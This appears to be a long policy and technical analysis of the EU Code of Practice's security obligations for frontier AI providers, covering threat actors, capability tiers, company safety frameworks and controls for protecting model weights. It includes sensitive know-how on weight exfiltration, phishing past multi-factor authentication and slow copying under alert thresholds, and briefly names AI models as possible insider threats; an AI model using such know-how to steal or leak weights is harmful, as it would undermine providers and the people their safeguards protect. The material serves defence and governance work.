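The Code does not explicitly state whether a Security Goal must include state attackers. On a narrow reading, the Goal can leave them out, because the drafters defined the outside attacker as "non-state" and removed the draft's reference to levels designed for stronger attackers. They could have added states to the list if they had wanted every signatory to consider them. The principle of proportionality also counts against requiring protection that a private company may be unable to provide.

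RAND's later work partly supports that last argument. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how to protect the techniques behind AI models from the same five classes of attacker. They find that the two highest levels of protection require large sacrifices, such as isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, and might need government help. However, they expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for techniques than for weights, because techniques spread through conversations and documents while weights can stay on a few secured servers. So their finding doesn't rule out a company protecting its weights against OC4.

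On a broad reading, a provider of one of the strongest models has to include states among the attackers it defends against. The word "non-state" limits only the defined outsider category, so states fit naturally under "other expected threat actors". Measure 6.1 also ties the choice of attackers to the capabilities of the models. The weights of more capable models are worth more to an intelligence service, so the provider should expect stronger attackers as its models improve. The Code's rule of interpretation, which puts the mitigation of systemic risk first, also supports this reading.

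The disagreement is about whose expectations count. If "expected" means whatever the signatory expects, a company could avoid the duty by not looking into who might attack it. The Code's purpose is better served by reading the word as what a well-informed company would expect. A provider of a leading model would then find it hard to leave states out, since RAND considers it necessary to account for high-priority state operations. This makes the broad reading more convincing for leading models. It is less convincing for a model well behind the leaders, which may offer a state little that it can't get elsewhere.

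The broad reading doesn't specify how capable a state the provider must plan for. OC4 operations are far more common than OC5 operations, which the most capable states reserve for a handful of priorities. A provider could include OC4 and exclude OC5, but it would have to justify this by risk as well as cost, because Commitment 6 requires the risks from theft to be acceptable. A government that steals a model to help its own companies harms the provider without necessarily creating a systemic risk, but it would create one if it used the model to attack power grids.

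Signatories have an incentive to set a narrow security goal, because they must stop every attacker they name in it or break their commitment. If a signatory concludes that it can't stop a named attacker and that the resulting risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding with the model until it has reduced the risk. The main check on narrow goals is the Model Report, where the AI Office can see which attackers the signatory left out.

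A provider's own government could also be an expected attacker. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. The Code makes no exception for a provider's own government, though few companies would want to name theirs in a document for a foreign regulator.

### What EUR 1 million buys when AI does the work

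The budget in the Code's definition made sense when an attacker had to pay people for almost all of the work. If "several months" means six months, ten professionals provide 60 months of labour, so a budget of EUR 1 million allows about EUR 16,700 per month of labour, including tools and equipment.

If AI did three-quarters of the work at negligible cost, the same ten people could carry out an operation that used to take 240 months of labour, or forty professionals over the same period. An OC4 operation takes 1,200 months of labour (100 people for a year), which the small team could match if AI did 95% of the work. The team would still lack an intelligence service's legal cover, wiretaps and agents, so AI would bring it closer to OC4 mainly in purely digital attacks.

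AI can already do some of this work. The CyberGym-E2E score of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model, shows that it can find and reproduce real software flaws, but not that it could get through a defended network unnoticed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is more direct evidence.

RAND's scores for attackers may be out of date as a result. In 2024, RAND marked seven of its 38 attack methods as able to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five methods specific to AI systems. It did not mark the search for unknown software flaws.

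The Code's definition of non-state external threats can be read in two ways when attackers use AI. It could fix the attacker's budget, in which case the attacker becomes more capable whenever AI makes hacking cheaper. Or it could fix the attacker's skill at roughly that of ten human professionals, in which case a more capable group falls under "other expected threat actors". The second reading fits the words "roughly comparable to" better. Under that reading, one mediocre hacker with good AI tools can also count as a non-state external threat, so the category could include many more people.

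More attackers make more attempts, so a provider is more likely to lose its weights even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If every operation has an independent 5% chance of success, a provider facing one operation a year has a 5% chance of losing its weights that year, and a provider facing twenty has a 64% chance. A Security Goal that describes only the attackers' strength leaves this out, so a provider should also consider how many attacks it expects.

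Because AI keeps changing what attackers can do, a provider needs a trigger for revising its goal. One possible trigger is the threshold for hacking ability in METR's template, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A provider whose model reaches such a threshold should assume that attackers will soon have similar help, if they don't already.

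### A Security Goal for an invented company

Veldmark, an invented company, offers a model called Veldmark 2 through an online service and rents its servers from a cloud company. The model is better than any open one but well behind the best closed models. Veldmark expects its next model to catch up with the leaders within nine months. Its Security Goal could read:

> Our security must stop three kinds of attacker from copying, releasing or altering our models' weights. The first is non-state groups of up to thirty experienced professionals with a year, EUR 5 million, major attack infrastructure and the best AI models available for download. This category includes the Code's non-state external threat. The second is any employee, contractor, cloud technician or AI model with access to sensitive systems, whether acting alone or for someone else, including a state. We also protect against accidental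 leaks. The third, from the start of Veldmark 3's training, is state teams of up to 100 specialists with a year, EUR 10 million and the power to intercept communications. We do not claim to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, for reasons given in our Model Report. We will review this goal every six months, and immediately if a model passes our next risk threshold for hacking.

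Veldmark defends against attackers who spend more than the Code's EUR 1 million because it expects criminals and rivals to do so for weights as valuable as its own. From the start, it covers agents placed by a state, since these are insiders, but it covers outside attacks by states only from Veldmark 3 onwards. The AI Office might challenge that delay because a state could prefer a second-rate model with weak security to a better one that is harder to steal. Veldmark would then have to show why this is unlikely or cover outside attacks by states sooner.

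Stating which attackers the goal excludes also has a precedent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard of the AI company Anthropic clearly defines which attackers are in and out of scope. With such a statement, the AI Office can dispute an exclusion directly instead of having to infer it.

A company might write a vaguer goal, such as "We protect our models against sophisticated threat actors, including cybercriminals and insiders, in line with industry best practice." This mentions outsiders and insiders, but not how many people or how much money the criminals have. It also leaves unclear whether "insiders" includes AI models, cloud technicians and people who make mistakes. It omits any other attackers the company expects, and "best practice" describes the company's defences rather than the attackers they should stop.

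The problem shows up when the company tests its security. Suppose it pays testers EUR 30,000 for two weeks' work, and they fail to reach the weights. The company could claim to have met the vague goal, because two weeks of professional hacking is arguably "sophisticated". The same test would be far too weak to show that it had met Veldmark's goal, because the testers had less than 1% of the attacker's budget.

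## Raising security as the model becomes more capable

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory introduce its controls in stages, "appropriately in line with the increase in model capabilities". The signatory uses systemic risk tiers, which are capability levels it defines in its Framework, to decide when each stage begins.

### Tiers and the controls that go with them

For each of the four specified systemic risks, the Code of Practice requires measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. There must be at least one tier the model has not yet reached, so the signatory always has a next stage to plan for. In its Framework, the signatory describes at a high level the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution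 and may draw on forecasts made with other providers, but the signatory must explain its assumptions.

Veldmark, the invented company whose Security Goal appears above, might define these tiers for hacking:

| Tier | The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert | Attackers that security must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hour | Non-state groups and all insiders |
| 2 | Eight hours | Also state teams of up to 100 specialists |
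| 3 | 40 hours | Also the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Veldmark 2 is at tier 1, and the company expects Veldmark 3 to reach tier 2.

The provider chooses where each tier starts, and it can save a lot of money by starting a tier later. If the length of task that Veldmark's models can handle doubles every four months, moving tier 2 from eight hours to 80 would postpone the more expensive security by about 13 months. Martino Lena objects that providers don't have to disclose that they made such choices, which include what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly achieves this by requiring a signatory to justify to the AI Office how its tiers keep the risks acceptable, though the public may never see that justification.

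### What staging does not allow

Under Measure 6.2, the stages for adding security controls depend on the model's capabilities, so a provider can't delay a control because of its budget or a shortage of engineers. Once a model reaches a tier, the provider needs every control that the Security Goal requires at that tier. If Veldmark 3 reaches tier 2 while the company still has tier 1 security, a plan to install the missing controls by spring doesn't meet the requirement.

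Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only while its systemic risks are acceptable, and it must act in advance if it can foresee that they soon won't be. Taking a model off the market, one of the Measure's remedies, does little to prevent theft because the weights stay on the provider's servers. Pausing training is more useful because it keeps the weights from becoming more dangerous while the provider installs the missing controls.

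The Code is less clear about how much protection a provider may leave out early in training. Every Security Goal must include the Code's non-state outsider, and Measure 6.1 makes no exception for models early in training. A strict reading would require full protection against ten professional hackers on the first day of training, when the weights are close to random, and the staging clause would have little effect below the level of state attackers. A more sensible reading lets a provider build up to this protection while theft of the weights would pose no unacceptable risk. Veldmark could avoid the argument by writing the stages into its Security Goal.

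### How early to act

A provider that waits until a test shows a model at tier 2 will probably act too late. Tests can miss some of what a model can do, and the model may improve before the next test. The Code therefore requires a safety margin that allows for both problems and for the possibility that attackers get around mitigations.

Suppose Veldmark tests its models every two months, and its tests may understate by a fifth the length of task a model can handle. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41, between tests. Correcting for the understatement multiplies it by a further 1.25. A model that scores *h* hours today could therefore handle tasks of up to 1.41 × 1.25 × *h*, or about 1.77*h*, hours by the next test. Veldmark should treat tier 2 as reached once 1.77*h* reaches eight, which happens at a score of about 4.5 hours. At the assumed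 pace, this brings the tier 2 controls forward by a little over three months.

The Code doesn't prescribe a formula for the margin, and a signatory could justify a smaller one by testing more often. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a change in who has access. These tests matter for security even after release, because an update can move a model into a higher tier.

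### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a framework linking capabilities to security before the Code appeared. Anthropic describes the first version of its framework, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures.

The company weakened that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. For security, the two differ widely:

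| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve "ASL-3" protections, the standard from its earlier policy | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces scarce world-class experts in developing new weapons of these types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
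| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Ambitious research projects on security, plus logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

For the two more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic thinks developers probably need protection against capable state attackers, but it doesn't promise to have that protection itself. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, one reason is that RAND had judged robust security against states "currently not possible" without government help. But RAND wrote this about SL5, its highest level, so it doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable.

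Anthropic can also easily change what it does promise. It sets dated security goals in a public roadmap but calls them "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed a goal on testing its safeguards against misuse almost three months early. The same page is also the archive for goals that the company has "meaningfully modified". Thresholds can change too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. The Code permits such changes to a Framework, but a signatory has to record how and why it made them.

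Anthropic would risk breaching the Code if it copied its plan into a Security Goal. If a model passed the second threshold and theft by a state would pose an unacceptable risk, the stop rule would apply whether or not SL4 was practical. However, Anthropic writes that the policy isn't meant to cover every legal duty and that separate documents deal with rules that go further, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether the company complies.

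The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The framework describes the types of security controls a High model needs but does not name a class of attacker. For Critical models, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate security controls. This is close to the Code's stop rule, but it left OpenAI's engineers with no written security standard to build towards for Critical models. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

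Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security at about SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it.

The Code's minimum is higher than some of these standards. SL2 is meant to stop a lone hacker, but the Code requires protection against a team of ten outsiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as amended in May 2025, leaves out sophisticated insiders, but the Code's definition of an insider threat has no such exception. Either company may have better security than its framework commits it to, but it would need to show this to the AI Office, because the framework alone would not meet the Code.

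In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside reviewers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified a capability level at which they would pause development, and the Code's stop rule depends on such a threshold. The scores cover all kinds of risk management, so they are weak evidence about security specifically, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite.

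Anthropic may already be close to the last threshold in its table. The company counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress runs at twice the expected rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that METR found Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of AI tools. This doesn't prove Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November. If that part concerns automated research, Anthropic would need roughly SL4 security now to follow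 its own advice to the industry.

### A seven-month gap and a twelve-month control

In 2026, OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to a confirmed Critical one in about seven months. It first treated a model as High in February, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

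A safety margin should lead a company to pause even when the Critical level is only a possibility, and Measure 4.2 requires it to pause work that lacks the necessary controls. But the episode also suggests that OpenAI started late, because it had to stop some work on the model that was running without the new controls when the Critical level became a possibility.

A provider can avoid this by counting backwards from its forecast. Subtracting the months needed to install a control from the months until the next tier gives the latest time to start. If the next tier is seven months away and a control takes twelve months, the provider should have started five months ago. On OpenAI's timeline, the company would have needed to start a twelve-month control for the Critical level in September 2025, five months before it had even a High model.

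That is the most optimistic version, because it leaves no time for tests or a safety margin. If Veldmark faces the same gap, wants the three-month margin calculated above and needs a month to test the finished control, it should have started nine months ago (7 − 3 − 12 − 1 = −9). The forecast may also be wrong. If seven months is the median estimate, there is an even chance that the tier arrives sooner, so the early end of the range is a better basis for planning controls that take long to build.

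The example shows a weakness in the Code's planning rules, which require only one tier that the model hasn't reached and a forecast for the next one. If the model reaches a new tier every seven months, work on a control that takes twelve months to install must start 1.7 tiers ahead (12 ÷ 7). A Framework could therefore meet the minimum and still omit the tier for which work should start today. The periodic Framework assessment helps somewhat because signatories must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next twelve months. A provider with slow controls would do better to define at least two future tiers and record how long each control takes to install.

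Building work is likely to cause long delays. A provider can change its access rules within days, but it may need many months to move its models into a new, more secure data centre. It should therefore start with the slowest controls, even if faster ones would stop more attacks.

If Veldmark is already five months late, it can delay the model by five months or look for a control that achieves the same objective and is quicker to put in place. It could also try to keep the model below the tier, for instance by removing material on hacking from the training data. Delay is less disruptive before training than during it, because the dangerous weights don't exist yet and the company can use its computers for something else.

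Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next leading model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment with human intentions, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of its security work, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

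Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress, according to Mint. The start of training would then depend on the state of the company's security, as it should under the Code. But Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough. The delay is also much shorter than the five months in the example, so it shows that a leading company will accept a short delay to improve security, but not whether it would accept a long one.

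### Whether weak security at a rival is an excuse

A long delay lets competitors catch up, and some companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards in response. A "marginal-risk clause" allows this when a rival has released something similarly dangerous, on the grounds that the developer's own model then adds little risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework has such a clause, but it requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Conversely, Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

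On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The German trade site Digital Magazin reports that a provider must also document which rival model it is comparing itself with and which checks it will still carry out, and that the AI Office may reject the evidence. It adds that the AI Office has not settled on a method for judging such claims. CADE's account doesn't contain these details, so a provider shouldn't treat them as established rules.

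Anthropic gives the best argument for such clauses in explaining its 2026 rewrite. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on leading models. A simpler argument also applies to theft, since a thief who can easily steal a rival's equally capable model has little need to attack a well-defended company. The Code's exemption for models inferior to one that anyone can download reflects similar reasoning.

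But a rival's badly guarded model is still harder to get than a downloadable one, because most criminals can't obtain its weights until someone steals them and passes them on. Each additional weak target also gives thieves another chance. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If one company reduces its own risk to 5%, the combined chance falls by a third, to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), even if its rival does nothing.

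The benefit shrinks if the rival's security is very weak. With a 90% chance of theft at the rival, the same improvement lowers the combined chance only from 92% to 90.5%. A marginal-risk clause therefore makes some sense in extreme cases, but a provider would need to know how well its rival protects its weights, and companies keep most of that secret. These clauses suit safety mitigations better than security because anyone can test whether a rival's public model refuses dangerous requests.

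The Code's wording also makes the excuse hard to use. Measure 4.2 depends on the systemic risks "stemming from the model", meaning the signatory's own model, and has no exception for competition. Signatories draft their own acceptance criteria, so one could try to add an exception by counting only the risk that its model adds to what rivals have already created. But it would have to justify that criterion to the AI Office, and it could hardly call a rival's poor security exceptional if poor security were common in the industry.

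## Securing the network and every stored copy of the weights

A signatory has to protect its own weights even if its competitors protect theirs poorly. Appendix 4 starts with the company network. The weights should never be on an office laptop, but engineers use laptops to log in to the servers that hold them, so an attacker who takes over an engineer's account can reach whatever the engineer can.

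### The company network

Part 4.1 has four objectives: to prevent unauthorised network access, and to reduce the risks from social engineering, from malware and portable devices, and from software flaws. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* divides the listed measure for network access into eight controls. Several are ordinary office security, such as strong passwords, a ban on shared accounts and a separate guest network. RAND suggests in its later study of algorithmic insights that most leading developers may already follow the practices at its lower security levels.

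Ordinary controls still matter for weights because attackers try the easy routes first. RAND reports that 6% of all passwords come from the 1,000 most common ones. If a company let its 1,000 employees choose their own passwords, an attacker who tried those common ones on every account could expect to get into about 60 accounts.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough. But a fake login page can pass both the password and the code to the real site within seconds. RAND cites a criminal service that reportedly gets past multi-factor authentication for $400 a month. A hardware security key blocks this attack by tying each login to the website's address, so a login made on the fake site doesn't work on the real one. RAND's benchmarks require these keys for access to weights at SL2 and above. The Code doesn't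 specify the type of second factor, so a signatory that relied on text-message codes would have the listed measure in place, but it would struggle to meet a Security Goal that includes defending against ten professional hackers.

802.1X is a standard for checking devices before they join a network. When someone plugs a laptop into a network socket or connects to the wireless network, the network equipment blocks everything except the login until a central server has approved the device or its user. This stops an intruder who plugs a small computer into a meeting room socket, but it doesn't stop malware on an approved laptop. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones because their signal can reach the street. Visitors' devices, which the company can't vet, belong on a guest network with no route to internal systems.

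Zero trust architecture limits what attackers can do once they are inside a network. On many older networks, any connected device could reach most internal systems. Under zero trust, each system checks who is making each request, which device they are using, and whether they need the resource. An attacker who takes over a recruiter's laptop can read the recruiter's files but can't reach the servers that store the weights.

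Companies use the term "zero trust" for very different protections. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes four stages of maturity, and RAND assigns one to each of its first four security levels. The Code doesn't name a stage, but the outside attacker it describes closely resembles the one in SL3, so RAND's stage for SL3, "Advanced", is a natural benchmark. RAND also introduces 802.1x only at SL3, so these two controls go beyond what RAND expects of a company with basic security.

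Email filtering is the only measure the Code lists against social engineering. It removes many suspicious attachments and links, but it can't stop a phone call from someone who claims to work in the IT department. RAND adds practice attacks, in which the security team sends staff fake phishing messages and trains those who respond.

The Code requires only "policies" for USB drives and other removable media. A written rule is weak protection, since one employee who ignores it may be enough to let an attacker in. For about $80, an attacker can buy a drive that poses as a keyboard and types commands as soon as someone plugs it in. RAND recommends enforcing such rules through software where possible, for instance by blocking any USB device the company hasn't approved. This also makes it harder to carry weights out of the building.

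Software updates close flaws that attackers may already know about. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The Code requires "regular" updates but sets no deadline. RAND's SL2 allows seven days for security updates on staff devices and 21 days on production systems. For critical updates, SL3 shortens these limits to two days on staff devices and seven on production systems.

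These deadlines date from 2024. Now that attackers can use AI to find software flaws, even a week may be too long to leave a server that holds weights unpatched. Updates also can't fix a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, which is one reason to limit what each account can access.

### One trillion weights, 239 copies

The Code requires a secure internal register of all devices and locations where weights are stored. A provider needs this register first because it can't encrypt, guard or delete a copy it doesn't know about.

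A model's storage size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used for each, so one trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes (TB). A thief may not need all of that, because RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits (half a byte) per weight. The stolen file would then be 0.5 TB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 67 minutes (0.5 × 10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^9 = 4,000 seconds).

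Checkpoints can be much larger than the finished model because resuming training also requires the values the training algorithm keeps for each weight. In a common set-up, these add 12 bytes per weight, which brings a full checkpoint of the same model to 14 TB.

Suppose that Veldmark 3 has one trillion weights. Shortly after launch, its copies might be distributed as follows:

| Where the copies are | Number | Size of each | Total | Details the register should record |
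|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | 20 | 14 TB | 280 TB | Training run and stage; reason for keeping it |
| Main copies in three cloud regions | 3 | 2 TB | 6 TB | Cloud company, region and account; who controls the keys |
| Local disks of inference servers, which answer customers' requests | 200 | 2 TB | 400 TB | Group of servers; date of last wipe |
| Compressed copies for research | 10 | 0.5 TB | 5 TB | Researcher, purpose and expiry date |
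| Outside evaluator | 1 | 2 TB | 2 TB | Contract; safeguards removed; proof of deletion |
| Backups of checkpoints | 5 | 14 TB | 70 TB | Serial numbers of the drives; storage site |

A 2 TB model has become 239 copies totaling 763 TB, and a thief needs only one. For each copy, the register should also show the model version, the exact device, the person responsible, the creation and planned deletion dates, and which encryption key decrypts it. The Code requires only devices and locations, but without the other details a provider can't tell whether a copy should still exist. The register must not contain the keys themselves, because anyone who steals it would already know where the copies are.

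People forget to fill in forms, so the storage system should create the entry when it creates the copy. Having fewer copies also helps. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations where researchers can't make their own copies. At most 20 people can copy the full weights, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

An outside evaluator's copy of the weights may be the hardest to control because it is on another organisation's computers. The Code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security, but a provider can avoid giving them a copy by having them work on the provider's own servers.

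### Stopping copies to unmanaged devices

The provider also has to prevent unauthorised copying of the weights to "unmanaged devices". The Code doesn't define the term, which normally means devices that the company's IT department doesn't administer, such as a personal laptop or a supplier's server. The listed measure is access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

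An alert alone doesn't prevent copying. If it reaches a security engineer's inbox at midnight and the transfer takes 67 minutes, the weights will have been copied before anyone reads it. To achieve the Code's objective, the system has to block the transfer automatically and allow it only after someone approves it.

An alert rule that looks for particular file names will miss a thief who renames, compresses or splits the file. Measuring the total amount of data that leaves each device is more reliable. A thief can still stay below the alert threshold by copying slowly, but this gives the company more time to notice.

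### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without the key. The Code requires 256-bit security for weights in storage and in transit, which means an attacker trying every possible key would face 2^256 of them. RAND requires 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits for storage from SL2. Nobody can try even 2^128 keys today, so the higher figure mainly guards against future advances.

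A provider could fail to meet the 256-bit standard without realising it. Many secure internet connections encrypt data with a 256-bit key, but the two computers agree on that key through a method that provides only about 128 bits of security. On a strict reading of the standard, such a connection doesn't comply. The provider can avoid this by encrypting the weights before sending them, using a 256-bit key that the receiving site already has.

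Samwald and colleagues also leave some doubt about when encryption is necessary, because the measure calls for weights that are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". A provider might argue that a checkpoint it deletes after an hour doesn't need encryption. This argument is weak if the checkpoint is from late in training, because an hour is almost long enough to steal a compressed copy.

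### Where to keep the keys

It is much easier to steal a key than to break the encryption. If a server keeps the key in an ordinary file beside the weights, anyone who copies the disk gets both. The Code therefore lists storage on the computer's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A typical arrangement works in five steps:

1. The server encrypts the weights with a data key.
2. The TPM encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the chip. The server can store the result on its disk, because only that chip can decrypt it.
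3. Each time the server starts, the TPM records a digital fingerprint of the start-up software.
4. The TPM releases the data key only if the fingerprints match those the provider has approved.
5. The server's main processor uses the data key to decrypt the weights, since the TPM is far too slow to process terabytes.

A thief who takes only the disk can't read its contents, and an intruder who restarts the server with altered software doesn't get the key. But after the fourth step the data key is in the server's memory, so an attacker who controls the running server may be able to read the key there.

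A TPM protects keys for one machine, which is awkward in a large cluster. If 3,000 servers have to load the same file, the provider needs 3,000 encrypted copies of the data key, one for each chip. It has to replace all of them when it changes the key, and add a new one whenever it installs a server. These updates take little computation, but it is difficult to keep thousands of machines synchronized.

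A central hardware key store avoids this. The provider keeps its master keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that serves many computers. When a server needs the weights, it proves its identity, and the module decrypts the data key for it and logs the request. The provider can cut off a suspicious server by withdrawing one permission. RAND's benchmarks support this approach, since they require a key management system from SL2 and mention TPMs only as a feature of modern devices. The main drawback is that an attacker who takes over the store can unlock every copy, and that no server can load the model if the store fails.

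A provider can combine the two by using each server's TPM to prove that the server started with approved software. The central store checks this proof before releasing a key. It can also check the register and refuse any device that isn't listed, so an unregistered encrypted copy stays unreadable. Because the master keys aren't on a TPM, a cautious provider would report this arrangement to the AI Office as an alternative to the listed measure.

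Once a server has the key, the Code allows it to decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This rule is easy to break by accident. A computer that runs short of memory may move some of its contents to disk, and a program that crashes may save its memory for engineers to examine. Either can leave readable weights on a disk, so the provider has to turn these functions off or encrypt what they save. Memory chips also don't lose their contents immediately, and RAND cites 2008 research on recovering encryption keys from memory after a computer has lost power. Confidential computing, which encrypts memory while the model is running, offers some protection against this.

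### Typical failures and their signs

RAND describes several companies that lost data through a forgotten or badly protected copy. Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 TB of data, equivalent to 19 copies of a 2 TB model, because an access token opened more files than they intended. The data included backups of employees' computers with passwords and keys, which an attacker could have used to get further into the network. At Uber, attackers exploited database backups stored in a less secure environment than the live system.

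A provider can look for signs of such failures before a thief finds them:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| A researcher's "temporary" copy is missing from the register | A search finds a very large file with no entry |
| A shared link or token opens too much | Accounts that aren't on the access list download files |
| A server keeps its key beside the encrypted weights | The server loads the model without a request in the key store's log |
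| A crash leaves readable weights on a disk | Disk use jumps by hundreds of gigabytes after the crash |
| A discarded drive still holds weights | The register lists the drive, but nobody has a record of its destruction |
| A cloud host controls access to a copy | The provider can't say who may enter the building or use the keys |

Comparing totals is an easy way to find missing entries. Veldmark's register adds up to 763 TB. If its disks hold 777 TB of model files, the 14 TB difference is exactly the size of one checkpoint, so someone has probably kept an extra one. This check covers only storage Veldmark can inspect, so it wouldn't reveal a copy on an employee's home computer.

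### Guarding and inspecting the buildings

RAND warns that encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker with physical access to the machines. An intruder can attach a device that records passwords or keys, then wait for an authorised person to log in. Almost 12% of the more than 20,000 American data breaches in a public database involved a physical element, although the database may define that term loosely. RAND also cites a 2007 press report that masked thieves stormed a shared data centre in Chicago, which had been robbed before.

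Under the Code, only people who need access may enter data centres and "other sensitive working environments", which presumably include offices where engineers work directly with the weights. Providers must also inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers. It suggests searching for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. Searching for devices takes more skill, because a recording device can be as small as a cable plug.

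RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes much stricter sites, purpose-built for RAND's highest security level, with restricted entry, fixed software and "data diodes", which let data travel in only one direction. Unlike RAND's 2024 guide, it finds that developers can already reach this level with proven technology. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for most commercial services.

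### Who inspects a rented data centre

Many providers don't own the buildings where their models run. The Code doesn't specify who has to carry out the inspections, but the signatory made the commitment and is responsible for meeting it. The AI Office supervises the model provider, not the owner of the building.

How much the provider can inspect depends on what it rents. If it rents floor space for its own servers, it can usually send staff to search its own racks, but not those of other tenants. If it rents the servers as well, as Veldmark does, the cloud company probably won't let customers in to search, so the provider depends on the cloud company's inspections and on reports from outside auditors. These reports can show that the building has a good search procedure, but they are weaker evidence that nobody has attached a device to a particular server since the audit.

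At SL2, RAND's guide counts storage in a standard cloud company's data centre as sufficient physical protection. At SL3, it calls for the organisation itself or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. SL3 also has rules for weights in the cloud, which require machines that the provider doesn't share with other customers and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND therefore probably had ordinary commercial landlords in mind, although the rule on physical security, read literally, would also exclude a cloud company that guards its own buildings.

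Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers and also develop their own models, so they can compete with their own cloud customers. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI wrote in October 2023 that it didn't distribute its unreleased weights to anyone outside the company except Microsoft. When a cloud company signs the Code, its promise to protect its own models doesn't automatically extend to its customers' models.

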